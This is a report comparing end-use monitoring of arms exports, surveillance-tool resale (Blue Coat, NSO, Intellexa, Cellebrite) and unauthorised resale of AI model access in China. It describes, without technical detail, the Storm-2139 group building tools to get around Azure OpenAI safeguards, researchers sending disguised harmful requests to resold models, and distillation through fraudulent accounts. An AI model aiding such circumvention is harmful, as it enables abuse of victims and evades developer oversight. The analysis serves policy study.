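GAO's 2025 audit examined what happened to the reports at the State Department, which decides whether a country has broken its promises. As of February 2025, DSCA was tracking 158 incidents. Embassy staff reported most of them, but at least 12 reports came from news stories or social media and 15 from the countries themselves. For 76 of the 158 incidents, the tracker had no information on the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. Of the 53 cases still open, 23 were more than three years old.

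In April 2022 the department learned that an adversary had obtained American equipment, including an anti-tank missile. The tracker had the missile's serial number and listed the case as closed, but the official responsible told GAO that he had not investigated it. The same office had an open report that a terrorist organisation had received an American military vehicle, and the official in charge couldn't remember the allegation.

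The department reported three violations to Congress between January 2019 and February 2025. It couldn't show whether it had considered reporting more than 150 other incidents. GAO selected 12 incidents, each involving a different country, and found that officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation.

A Pentagon official told GAO that embassy staff, too, might not report badly secured night-vision devices because they feared harming relations with the country.

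GAO describes cases in which monitoring had consequences. After one unauthorised transfer, the State Department paused security assistance to the country and redirected millions of dollars it had planned to spend there. The department accepted all six of GAO's recommendations, including setting clear rules on what to report and deadlines for investigations.

Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025* describes a presidential order from February 2026 that calls for a review of enhanced monitoring and reform of the retransfer process. The order also seeks to promote arms sales, so the review could lead to lighter checks.

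### Inspections by Switzerland and Germany

European exporters have traditionally relied on written promises from buyers, but a Swiss case showed how these can fail. In 2003 and 2004 the Swiss company RUAG supplied about 225,000 hand grenades to the United Arab Emirates, which had promised not to re-export them. In 2012 a Swiss newspaper published a photograph of one of the grenades in Syria. A joint Swiss and Emirati investigation concluded that the UAE had given some of them to Jordan in 2004, and that they had gone from there to Syria.

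Switzerland suspended export licences for the UAE during the investigation. It then tightened its rules so that it could require buyers to allow inspections on their territory. Under the old rules, the UAE's broken promise had gone undiscovered for eight years, until a photograph revealed it.

Germany decided in 2015 to introduce inspections, mainly for small arms sold outside the EU, NATO and a few closely allied countries. A buyer must agree to them before Germany grants the licence. German officials then visit the country to check whether the buyer still has the weapons. They made their first visit, to India, in 2017, and have usually made only a handful a year since. Germany can refuse further exports to a country that breaks its promises or turns the inspectors away.

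An earlier German case involved an intermediary inside the buyer's own government. Between 2006 and 2009 the gunmaker Heckler & Koch sold thousands of G36 rifles to Mexico's defence ministry, which passed them on to state police forces. Germany had not wanted the rifles to reach four Mexican states with poor human rights records, but many did. Some went to police in Iguala, where 43 students disappeared in 2014. In 2019 a court in Stuttgart ordered the company to forfeit €3.7 million and convicted two former employees over false end-use statements. A government that buys one AI licence for all its agencies could hide the final user in the same way.

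Article 11 of the Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires member countries to take measures to prevent the diversion of weapons. An exporter must assess the risk of diversion before a sale and consider ways to reduce it, such as joint programs with the importing country. It can also ask for more documents, examine the parties involved or refuse the sale. A country that detects diversion must take appropriate measures, which may include warning the other countries affected.

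The Arms Trade Treaty addresses abuse by the intended buyer mainly through Article 7, which requires exporters to assess before export whether the weapons could contribute to serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The treaty doesn't require inspections after delivery. More than 110 countries have joined. The United States signed in 2013 but never ratified the treaty, and announced in 2019 that it did not intend to.

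### How weapons compare with AI access

The table compares a weapon with a model on the seller's servers and with a closed model on the buyer's disconnected servers. "Seller" here includes a cloud company that runs the model.

| | Weapon | Model on the seller's servers | Closed model on the buyer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting items | Serial numbers | Accounts, and codes for each agency if the provider adds them | Inspectors can count servers, but not hidden copies |
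| Inspection on site | Shows whether the item is there and secure | Adds little about the traffic | Shows the hardware; use only if the buyer opens its logs |
| Logs | Few for most weapons | A record of every request, if someone keeps it | Whatever the buyer keeps, and it can edit them |
| Remote shut-off | Rare | Immediate | None, unless the seller built it in |
| Copying | Needs a factory | Buyer receives only answers | Quick and exact, if the buyer can extract the weights |
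| Updates | Buyer often needs the seller for major ones | Seller can change the model at any time | Buyer decides when to install them |
| Dependence on the seller | Parts, ammunition and repairs, often for decades | Constant, but the buyer may be able to switch to a competitor | Low |

Monitoring use is easier when the model runs on the seller's servers, because they can record every question a police unit asks, while a rifle keeps no record of whom it hit. In the earlier example, an agency sends 50,000 requests a day, 100 of them abusive. Reviewers who read a random 1% of that traffic would have about a 63% chance of seeing at least one abusive request on the first day, and 99.9% within a week. At two minutes per request, the review would take two people. Golden Sentry has no comparable check for routine equipment. But this review works only if the host keeps the text, the government lets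 outsiders read it, and the reviewers can recognise abuse when it looks like ordinary police work.

A seller can also stop a service much faster than it can stop the use of weapons already delivered. In March 2025 the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and the effect was immediate, but the American weapons already in Ukraine still worked. Iran bought F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and kept some of them flying for decades after it lost access to American spare parts.

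Arms exporters have slower but more lasting influence over buyers than AI developers do, because buyers depend on them more. An air force that flies American jets would need at least several years to replace them, so a threat to withhold parts matters even if it takes months to have an effect. A ministry that loses access to one AI model can often switch to another within days or weeks, so it may lose very little if only one developer cuts it off.

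Once a buyer holds a model's weights, they are harder to control than missiles because the buyer can copy them. An inspector counting missiles would notice if a country had given ten away, but a country that copies a model's weights for a neighbour's intelligence service still has its own copy, so the inspector finds nothing missing. Inspectors could look for signs of copying, such as broken seals on the servers or unexplained data transfers, but they would have to find them before the buyer removed them.

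AI misuse also leaves less evidence for outsiders. Reporters could identify the bomb in Dahyan from pieces of metal, and a photograph exposed the Swiss grenade. But if the police arrest a man because a model put him at the top of a list, he may never learn that a model was involved, much less which company built it, unless someone inside the police or the provider talks.

Arms monitoring also depends on powers that companies lack. The US government has embassies, intelligence agencies and agreements that require buyers to admit its officials. A developer normally has no right to visit a foreign police force that uses its model, though it may have better information than an embassy if it can read the force's prompts and the model's responses.

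If an American inspector did visit the police unit's disconnected servers and used methods like Golden Sentry's, she would check the machines' serial numbers, the door lock, the seals and the list of authorised users. If these were in order, she could rate the unit "Satisfactory", one of DSCA's four grades, even while officers were working through the model's latest list of names.

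## What happened when surveillance technology was resold?

Police and intelligence agencies often buy surveillance tools through a local firm, and the maker usually says it can't see how the agencies use them. In that respect the surveillance trade resembles the resale of AI models more closely than arms exports do. Officials have also inspected it much less than arms exports, so most of what is known about its abuses comes from researchers, leaks and lawsuits.

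A spyware maker has more reason to expect abuse than an AI developer does, because spyware is built to break into devices, while a general-purpose model has mostly harmless uses.

### Blue Coat filters in Syria

Blue Coat Systems, a California company, made devices that can monitor and block web traffic. US sanctions barred their sale to Syria. An order by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes how they got there anyway. Around August 2010, a man who called himself the general manager of a Damascus company asked a regional reseller for prices. The reseller passed the order to Computerlinks FZCO in Dubai, Blue Coat's authorised distributor in the Middle East, and in late October Computerlinks ordered eight devices from Blue Coat.

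Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dubai firm fined $2.8 million for shipping Blue Coat monitoring gear* records that Computerlinks told Blue Coat the devices it was reselling were going to Iraq and Afghanistan. The real customer was the Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, a state body that controlled Syrians' internet access, according to Privacy International's *US government cracks down on surveillance technology reseller*. Computerlinks made three such sales by May 2011, worth $1.4 million in total.

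In 2011 an activist group called Telecomix published nine days of logs from seven of the devices. Blue Coat at first denied that anyone had sold its equipment to Syria. It soon acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were active there and had been communicating with servers it controlled, according to *Planet Blue Coat* (2013) by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. The company said it had believed the devices were for Iraq's communications ministry.

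The devices' contact with Blue Coat's servers weakens that explanation. An internet address normally shows which country a device is in, so the company probably held records that contradicted the distributor's paperwork. No public evidence shows that anyone compared the two before the logs came out. Blue Coat could also have asked the Iraqi ministry whether it had ordered anything, much as American officials do when they check a commercial arms sale.

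*Behind Blue Coat* (Dalek and Senft, 2011) documented more of the devices in Syria and others in Burma. In April 2013 Computerlinks agreed to accept independent audits and pay $2.8 million, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2013) described as the legal maximum. BIS also penalised Aramex Emirates, a freight company that had forwarded two shipments to Syria. According to BIS, Aramex staff had received a circular in 2009 telling them not to move American products there, but the company cooperated and got a reduced penalty.

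Blue Coat itself paid no known penalty. It told CBS News that third parties had diverted its products "without our knowledge". *Blue Coat Pushed to Meet International Obligations* (Powell, 2013) reported that in July 2013 Citizen Lab again found Blue Coat devices in Syria, as well as in Iran and Sudan. A fine on one distributor could not remove devices already in place or block other routes into those countries.

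### Hacking Team and its go-betweens

Hacking Team, an Italian company, sold spyware that gave police remote access to a suspect's phone or computer. Some of its sales went through other surveillance companies. *Mythical Beasts* (Graham, Roberts and Bansal, 2025), a study of the spyware market for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, identifies two of these companies. RCS Lab helped sell the spyware to government agencies in Bangladesh, Pakistan and Turkmenistan from as early as 2012. VASTech, a South African company, connected Hacking Team with customers in its region.

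Citizen Lab reported in 2014 that someone had used Hacking Team's spyware against journalists at an Ethiopian television station based abroad. The company's stated policy was to investigate such reports and, if necessary, stop supporting the customer. Outsiders learned how it applied this policy in July 2015, when a hacker published a huge number of its internal files. Leaked emails showed that Hacking Team had suspended its customer, an Ethiopian agency, after a second Citizen Lab report in March 2015, but was discussing a new contract with the agency within a few months.

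Italy withdrew the company's general export licence in 2016, so the company needed separate permission for each sale outside the EU. The files also exposed the roles of RCS Lab and VASTech, which Graham and colleagues say became known only through hacked and leaked data.

### Pegasus in Mexico

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and switch on its microphone and camera. Mexican government agencies bought it through local resellers. In 2014, one of them, Grupo Tech Bull, sold it to the attorney general's office for about $32 million. According to Graham and colleagues, official documents released by a later Mexican government suggest that the resellers wrote misleading contracts that hid both the product and NSO's name.

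The contracts hid much less from NSO, which presumably knew who its real customers were. It needed an Israeli export licence to sell Pegasus, and someone had to install the system for the agency.

Starting in 2017, Citizen Lab and Mexican rights groups showed that people had received Pegasus links in ordinary-looking text messages. The targets included journalists, lawyers, campaigners for a tax on sugary drinks, and international experts investigating the disappearance of the 43 students in Iguala, the case in which German rifles had reached the local police.

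NSO said it sold only to governments, to fight crime and terrorism. It has since said it ended contracts with several customers over misuse, mostly without naming them. In Mexico, prosecutors tried a technician from one of the intermediary firms over the surveillance of the journalist Carmen Aristegui. A judge acquitted him in January 2024.

The heaviest official measure came in November 2021, when the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed companies. The department said NSO had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists, embassy workers and others. The listing held NSO responsible for its customers' conduct in general, not for Mexico's in particular.

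### Intellexa's view into its customers' systems

Intellexa, a group of companies behind the Predator spyware, owned some of its resellers and also used outside ones. The Atlantic Council's March 2026 *Mythical Beasts* brief on intermediaries describes a 2021 sale of surveillance technology to Bangladesh. Intellexa's reseller Passitora sold the product to Toru Group, a Swiss broker operating from the British Virgin Islands, and the product then went to Bangladesh.

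In December 2025, Inside Story, Haaretz and the WAV Research Collective published leaked files indicating that Intellexa, the maker of Predator, could see what the spyware collected for at least some customers, even though Predator, like Pegasus, normally stores this data on a server in the customer's country. Amnesty International's *To Catch a Predator* (2025), which analyses the files, describes a mid-2023 training video for Intellexa's support staff.

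In the video, an instructor uses TeamViewer, an ordinary commercial program for controlling another computer, to connect to a system on a customer's premises. The program's control panel lists at least ten apparent customers under code names such as Dragon, Eagle and Falcon. When a staff member asks whether this is a test system, the instructor says it is a live "customer environment". For the next half hour the instructor browses its logs. They include an attempt to infect the phone of someone in Kazakhstan, with the target's internet address and the phone's software version. (The attempt apparently failed.)

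Another window on the same computer shows a login page with the username already filled in. Amnesty International concludes that this is the login page for the control panel where customers choose targets and read what the spyware has collected. Nothing in the video indicates that the customer had approved the connection.

Amnesty International cautions that the video doesn't show that Intellexa could reach every customer, or that it could do so at all times. The video also doesn't show anyone reading a victim's messages. But it does show that keeping a system on the customer's premises doesn't necessarily prevent the supplier from seeing into it. Complicated systems break down, and whoever repairs them often needs access. If an AI developer tells a court that it can't see a partner's servers, the court could usefully ask who maintains them and how.

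Researchers had found the abuse years before the leak. In 2021, Citizen Lab identified Predator on the phone of Ayman Nour, an exiled Egyptian politician, and it later found the spyware on the phone of Thanasis Koukakis, a Greek journalist. The leaked files confirmed that the spyware was Intellexa's. Intellexa has always declined to answer Amnesty International's detailed questions. A lawyer for its founder, Tal Dilian, said he had "not committed any crime nor operated any cyber system" anywhere.

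Greece's data protection authority fined Intellexa in 2023 for not complying with its investigation, and the United States imposed sanctions the following year. In December 2025 four people, three of them linked to Intellexa, were on trial in Greece over the phone hacking. Use of Intellexa's Predator spyware continued despite the fine and sanctions. In the summer of 2025 a human rights lawyer from Pakistan's Balochistan province received a Predator link over WhatsApp. Amnesty International's *Angola* (2026) reports that someone also used Predator to hack a prominent Angolan journalist. Amnesty asked Intellexa what checks it made on its customers' human rights records but had received no reply by publication.

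### Cellebrite in Serbia

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, sells tools that unlock phones and copy their contents. Police need physical access to a phone to use them, and courts in many countries accept the results as evidence. In December 2024 Amnesty International reported that Serbian police and the country's security agency had used the tools on journalists and activists who were not suspected of serious crimes. In some cases, officers had then installed Serbian-made spyware on the unlocked phones.

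One target was Slaviša Milanov, a journalist whom police took to a station after a traffic stop. When he got his phone back, he noticed that its settings had changed and asked Amnesty to examine it.

Serbia's interior ministry received Cellebrite equipment through an unusually respectable supply chain. Norway paid for it and a United Nations agency, UNOPS, managed the purchase, as part of aid meant to help Serbia meet the conditions for joining the EU. Both knew the ministry was the customer and showed no sign of wanting to hide it, but that didn't prevent the abuse.

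Serbian police called the report inaccurate. In February 2025 Cellebrite said it had reviewed the allegations and stopped "the relevant customers" from using its products, but it didn't name the agencies. Amnesty then reported that police had used Cellebrite's tools on a student activist's phone in late December, after the first report came out.

No fine is known, but Cellebrite acted about ten weeks after the report appeared, without waiting for a court. Of the five makers, it responded most firmly to a specific complaint. It had a lot to lose because its shares trade in New York and its main customers are police forces in democracies, whereas Intellexa had no comparable reputation to protect.

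### What the Atlantic Council counted

These cases are a small part of the market. Graham and colleagues list 561 entities in 46 countries that took part in it at some point between 1992 and 2024. The list includes individuals and investors as well as companies, so not all of the entities are spyware makers.

The dataset starts with spyware makers that had left a public record, such as an entry in a company register. A maker qualified if it advertised spyware, if journalists or researchers had described it selling spyware, or if court records or leaks showed that it did. The dataset also includes the makers' investors, suppliers, holding companies and partners. Companies with no sign of having closed are counted as active in 2024, which probably overstates how many still are.

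The data on resellers and brokers is the weakest part of the dataset. The first edition, in 2024, identified only RCS Lab and VASTech as resellers. The second identifies seven new partners as resellers or brokers, but elsewhere counts ten in Mexico alone, none of which were in the first edition. The two figures are hard to reconcile. Graham and colleagues say that intermediaries are almost certainly underrepresented and that the increase may come from a wider search, so the data can't show whether resale is growing. Mexico may stand out mainly because its government released documents.

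The brief on intermediaries relies partly on anonymous interviews with people in the trade. It distinguishes brokers, who often sell a single component such as a way to break into a phone, from resellers, who may repackage a whole product, adapt it to local conditions and train the buyer. Resellers are closer to what an AI developer would call a regional provider.

The brief also gives several reasons for using intermediaries:

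- **To get around export rules.** In 2017 the spyware maker QuaDream set up its own reseller to promote its products outside Israel.
- **To get around the buyer's own law.** Bangladesh bans trade with Israel, but in 2018 it acquired Israeli-made surveillance technology through resellers in Hungary and Thailand.
- **To keep the maker's name out of sight**, as in Mexico.
- **To provide local help**, including training and technical support.

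The last reason is legitimate and probably the most common one in AI sales, but the intermediary has to be paid. Interviewees said that each broker in a chain adds 10 to 15% to the price. Three brokers each adding 15% would raise a $1 million price to about $1.52 million. In Poland, the reseller MATIC sold Pegasus to the anti-corruption bureau at a markup of nearly $1.5 million. An intermediary with that much at stake has little reason to ask questions that might lose the sale.

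### WhatsApp's case against NSO

The fullest examination of a maker's own role came from a lawsuit by WhatsApp and its parent company, now called Meta. In spring 2019, Pegasus users tried to infect about 1,400 phones and other devices through WhatsApp's servers. WhatsApp detected the attacks, and the two companies sued NSO in California that October.

NSO argued that it had immunity because it acted for foreign governments. A trial judge rejected this argument in July 2020 and was also unconvinced that NSO had no part in the targeting, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group lawsuit re hacking WhatsApp users*. Insurance Journal's *US Court Rejects Israeli Firm's Immunity From Facebook Suit Over Malware* (2021) reports that an appeals court agreed 3–0 that NSO had no immunity.

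*Order re Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) then held, without a trial, that NSO was liable for breaking federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. NSO had taken WhatsApp's software apart and built a modified version, which its customers used to install Pegasus. NSO argued that its government clients had operated the spyware and obtained any information. The judge, Phyllis Hamilton, answered that the federal law also covers those who conspire to break it. She treated NSO's redesign of Pegasus, after WhatsApp had fixed the weakness, as proof of intent.

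She therefore didn't have to decide exactly who did what during an attack. But WhatsApp's filings, citing testimony by NSO's own executives, described the customers' role as "minimal", The Record reported. According to the filings, a customer supplied a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. CyberScoop reported from the same filings that NSO kept using WhatsApp to install Pegasus until at least May 2020, months after WhatsApp sued it.

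The court ordered NSO to hand over Pegasus's code, but NSO made only part of it available, and only to Israeli citizens in Israel. As a sanction, the judge treated NSO's use of WhatsApp's Californian servers as deliberate, which helped establish that the court could hear the case.

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 for its costs and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, more than 376 times as much. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (2025) cut the punitive damages to $4,002,471, or nine times the costs. Only "particularly egregious" conduct could justify more, and the judge thought there had been too few cases about unlawful smartphone surveillance to say that NSO's conduct qualified. She added that a social consensus might emerge later. The final total of $4,447,190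 is roughly $3,200 for each targeted device.

The same order granted an injunction, which NSO had said could put it out of business. The injunction bars NSO from targeting WhatsApp but doesn't cover Meta's other services. It also doesn't apply to NSO's government customers, because they weren't parties to the case.

NSO has appealed the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) reports that Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during the appeal. Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), which ten other groups joined, supports WhatsApp. The appeal appears to be undecided as of early December 2026.

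Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt after a Meta investigator found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with features that the company associated with NSO's testing. But WhatsApp wouldn't explain in detail how he had found them, because spyware makers could use the information to avoid detection. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Hamilton ruled in October that the evidence wasn't "clear and convincing". An AI developer that accused a ministry of misuse in court could face the same choice between revealing how its monitoring works and losing the case.

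The damages go to WhatsApp, not to the people whose phones were attacked. Individuals have done worse in American courts. Hamilton's 2024 ruling lists three suits against NSO, including one by journalists at a Salvadoran newspaper, that other judges had dismissed because they lacked jurisdiction or thought the case belonged in another country's courts. An appeals court revived the Salvadoran case in 2025, but only so that the lower court could reconsider whether to hear it. WhatsApp won partly because it was an American company with servers in California, and the journalists whom the hypothetical ministry tracks have neither advantage.

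### How the makers' defences hold up

NSO's claim that it was only serving sovereign governments didn't protect it in court, though it did protect the governments, which escaped both the damages and the injunction. The claim is also incomplete as a moral argument, because a company chooses which states it sells to, and Cellebrite's decision on Serbia shows that it can also stop.

Makers more often say that they can't see what customers do. NSO told the European Data Protection Supervisor in 2023 that it "does not operate Pegasus and is not privy to the data collected". This may be true of the phones' content, since a company can run the systems that infect a phone without reading the data they collect. Cellebrite has a stronger case, because officers can use its tools on a phone in a locked room. But makers can have useful information without seeing the content. Blue Coat's devices were contacting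 the company's servers from Syria, and Intellexa's staff could open live logs.

Spyware makers have a legal reason to stay out of their customers' operations, or to say that they do. Amnesty International notes that a company that takes a direct part in operating its spyware may become liable for the misuse. If courts punish only the companies that check how their products are used, others will learn to avoid checking. AI developers have the same incentive when they decide whether to offer a foreign partner servers that nobody else can monitor.

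Blue Coat had the best case for blaming its distributor, since BIS found that the distributor had lied to the company. EFF (2013), a digital rights group, argued that a maker should still identify the ultimate purchaser, however many middlemen there are. That would be hard if every document were forged, but Blue Coat had other evidence to check the documents against. More recently, the chief executive of Memento Labs, formerly Hacking Team, said that a client had misused outdated versions of its spyware. If that is right, the company had lost control of its old versions, much as an AI developer loses control of a model once the weights are on someone else's servers.

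Makers also say that their products help police catch murderers and terrorists, and some of these claims are surely true. The WhatsApp case did little to test them. NSO's expert admitted that he had never seen Pegasus in use and knew of its successes only from public sources such as newspapers. Judge Hamilton disregarded press reports from both sides, including articles WhatsApp submitted about journalists and dissidents. No one outside the industry can say what share of the products' use is abusive.

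### Who found the abuse

| Case | Intermediaries | Who exposed it | Maker's response | Known penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Coat, Syria | Dubai distributor, regional reseller, Damascus company | Activists, then Citizen Lab | Denial, then admission; cooperated with investigators | $2.8 million for the distributor; a reduced penalty for a freight company |
| Hacking Team | RCS Lab and VASTech in some sales | Citizen Lab; a hacker | Suspended one customer, then discussed a new contract | Loss of its general export licence |
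| NSO, Mexico | Local resellers | Citizen Lab and Mexican rights groups | Says it has cut off several customers, mostly unnamed | US Entity List, for its sales in general |
| Intellexa | Its own resellers and outside brokers | Citizen Lab, Amnesty International and journalists | Declined to answer questions | Greek fine; US sanctions |
| Cellebrite, Serbia | UN agency, with Norwegian money | Amnesty International | Stopped the "relevant customers" | None known |

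Outsiders exposed the abuse in all five cases. WhatsApp, a company outside NSO, detected the 2019 attacks, and journalists learned before Microsoft did how the Israeli military was using Azure.

Five out of five can't be treated as a rate, however, since we know about these cases because outsiders published them. If a maker discovers misuse and quietly cuts off the customer, there may be no public record, so the list probably understates how often makers act on their own. It also leaves out undiscovered misuse, which could be much more common than the known misuse. The Mexican targets had suspicious text messages they could show researchers, and Milanov happened to notice his phone's settings. Someone whose phone was infected without a click, and who noticed nothing, would not appear in these reports.

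## What does the unauthorised resale of AI models show?

Spyware makers chose most of their resellers, but American AI developers also have to deal with many sellers they never approved and often can't identify. These sellers mainly serve customers in China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers its models.

### Who buys and who sells

*Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, Dagher and Xiao, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to models such as Claude and ChatGPT. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward customers' requests through accounts registered abroad. The Information first reported on the building in *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*, and got the number of sellers from one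 occupant. *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매* (안, 2026), a ZDNet Korea column, repeats The Information's estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of sellers serve the Chinese market. Such a wide range suggests that nobody has counted them.

The buyers are mostly ordinary users. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists professors, students, programmers, hobbyists and companies, as well as smaller resellers who buy in bulk. In May 2026, a dollar's worth of tokens usually cost about 1 yuan, or roughly 14 US cents.

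Suppose a programmer pays a reseller about $14 for tokens that Anthropic would sell for $100. A reseller that had paid list price would lose $86, so it must get its tokens for much less or earn money in some other way. According to Qian, sellers collect free trial credits, split one subscription among many customers, and sometimes use accounts opened with stolen cards. Some secretly supply a cheaper model, and some may sell their customers' conversations. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises a separate investigation by Matt Lenhard that also found free trials and stolen cards behind the discounts.

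Sometimes another customer pays for the resold access. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026) describes a software architect who received a $25,000 bill for usage he had not authorised, and an organisation whose charges reached nearly $1 million before it discovered the fraud. Okta sells identity security, so it has an interest in publicising such cases.

The largest known users of this market are Chinese AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. The three had exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the AI companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

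Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for export controls, so it has reasons to stress the problem. But in September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made similar accusations against six Chinese companies, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that companies worldwide use distillation, 안 reports.

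### Did buyers get the model they paid for?

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked what some of these services were selling. The researchers, most of them at the German security research centre CISPA, identified 17 services through the published code of academic projects and found 187 papers that had used them. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

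The researchers tested three of the 17 services, chosen partly for popularity. On each, they compared eight models with the developer's official version, for a total of 24 resold models. Qian and 안 both wrongly write that the researchers audited all 17 services.

The researchers used a fingerprinting program, which identifies a model by sending it chosen questions and comparing its answers with those of known models. When they tested the program on servers they had set up themselves, it was right 96% of the time and wrongly flagged a server running the correct model 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 resold models would be expected to fail by mistake, but eleven failed.

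Two services sold a "GPT-5" that answered like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China, and one of them charged OpenAI's full price. In four of the 11 mismatches, however, the answers looked like those of a larger or newer model than the one advertised.

The most quoted result comes from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% correctly through the official service and about 37% through the three resellers. One question concerned a woman in labour with heavy bleeding who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped to treat her. The official version chose the right answer in all three attempts, while the resold versions got it wrong every time.

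The MedQA scores are poor evidence of model swapping, though Qian cites them as an example, because all three resold versions matched the fingerprint of the real Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had reduced how much the model could reason before answering, which saves money. If so, the buyers got the right model with its settings changed, and checking only the model's identity would not have revealed the problem.

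The resold models gave less harmful answers than the official ones on some tests and more harmful answers on others, so nobody could predict their behaviour from tests of the official models. The researchers sent harmful requests, disguised in ways that sometimes get past safeguards, and scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. On one test, the official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, while the resold versions scored about 0.67. On another, one service's GPT-5 mini scored 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the official model.

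The researchers also found no link between a service's price and its accuracy, though 24 cases are too few to rule out a weak one. The tests date from late 2025 and cover models that developers have since replaced. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

### Storm-2139

Some sellers steal the access they resell. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft claims its servers were illegally accessed to make unsafe AI content*, Microsoft noticed in July 2024 that someone was using its Azure OpenAI Service to make forbidden content, and found that the access keys belonged to legitimate customers. A know-your-customer check on those customers would have found nothing wrong.

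Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia that December. A judge authorised the company to seize a website that Microsoft said was instrumental to the scheme (Law360, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network*, 2024).

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) gives the company's account of the group, which it calls Storm-2139. "Creators" built tools to get around the safeguards. "Providers" adapted the tools and sold them, often at several price levels. Users then made images with them, including non-consensual sexual images of celebrities. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Its proposed complaint alleges that one of them also had a tool for using Google's cloud with what appeared to be stolen keys, which would mean the problem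 was not confined to Azure.

The court granted a preliminary injunction, and Microsoft said it was preparing to refer the case to prosecutors in the United States and abroad. No final judgment or conviction appears to be public. The seizure unsettled the group, and several suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. But the trade in stolen access continued elsewhere, as the $25,000 bill from April 2026 shows.

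### What happens to the safety duties

Customer codes are no help here, because an unauthorised seller has every reason to hide its customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a reseller's account that looked like a single user's. More than a dozen unrelated customers used it to exchange tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a state-associated laboratory that planned to work with live orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

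The proposed research aimed to weaken a virus, and Anthropic's filters did not block it. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic concluded that it can't judge such work from the requests alone and needs to know who the user is and which institution they belong to. It can't learn either from a reseller account.

Banning the account would also cut off the seller's other customers. A student who used it to fix her code may have broken the rules on where Claude is available, but she has done no harm. If the seller is using a stolen key, disabling the key interrupts service for the company that owns it.

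Some people use an American model without choosing to. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. One of these customers, who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of one person's behaviour in footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu.

DeepSeek allegedly did the same with requests from engineers who were building a case-management system for a city's police. The engineers had made a tool that compared people's movements with police records. Anthropic's usage policy restricts this kind of surveillance, but the engineers had no reason to think the policy applied to them. Anthropic could read the requests, but it had no contract with the police bureau and no contact there whom it could question.

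The seller can keep everything that passes through its servers. In May, Qian wrote that nobody had verified whether sellers were systematically collecting and selling conversations. Four months later, Anthropic reported that SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, had bought records of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. It also said that MiniMax had used a shell company to run a reseller that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect training data. This is plausible, since a Chinese AI developer would otherwise have little reason to leave out its own models, but the omission doesn't prove it.

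The Chinese authorities seem to have taken at least part of this seriously. According to 안, who discloses a business relationship with MiniMax, China's internet regulator questioned all seven companies in Anthropic's September report and then concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had allegedly sent Chinese users' data, including police and military material, to an American company.

### Would stricter checks help?

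Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can act against all of them together. It can require users to verify their identity if their accounts show signs of resale, and it bans the accounts of those who fail. It also shares technical evidence with other developers, cloud companies and authorities.

Others want the government to do more. Feldman and his co-authors argue that the US government already has the tools to pursue the sellers. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, proposes using existing legal powers against Chinese distillation in escalating stages. Export law may not support such measures, because the US has traditionally not treated remote use of a model as an export.

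Zhang and colleagues also suggest reducing demand through cheaper access for academics and joint projects in which a researcher in a supported country runs the official queries. Developers could also offer a simple service that lets buyers check whether a model is genuine. This would expose sellers who swap models, but not those who deliver the real one to a customer who isn't allowed to have it.

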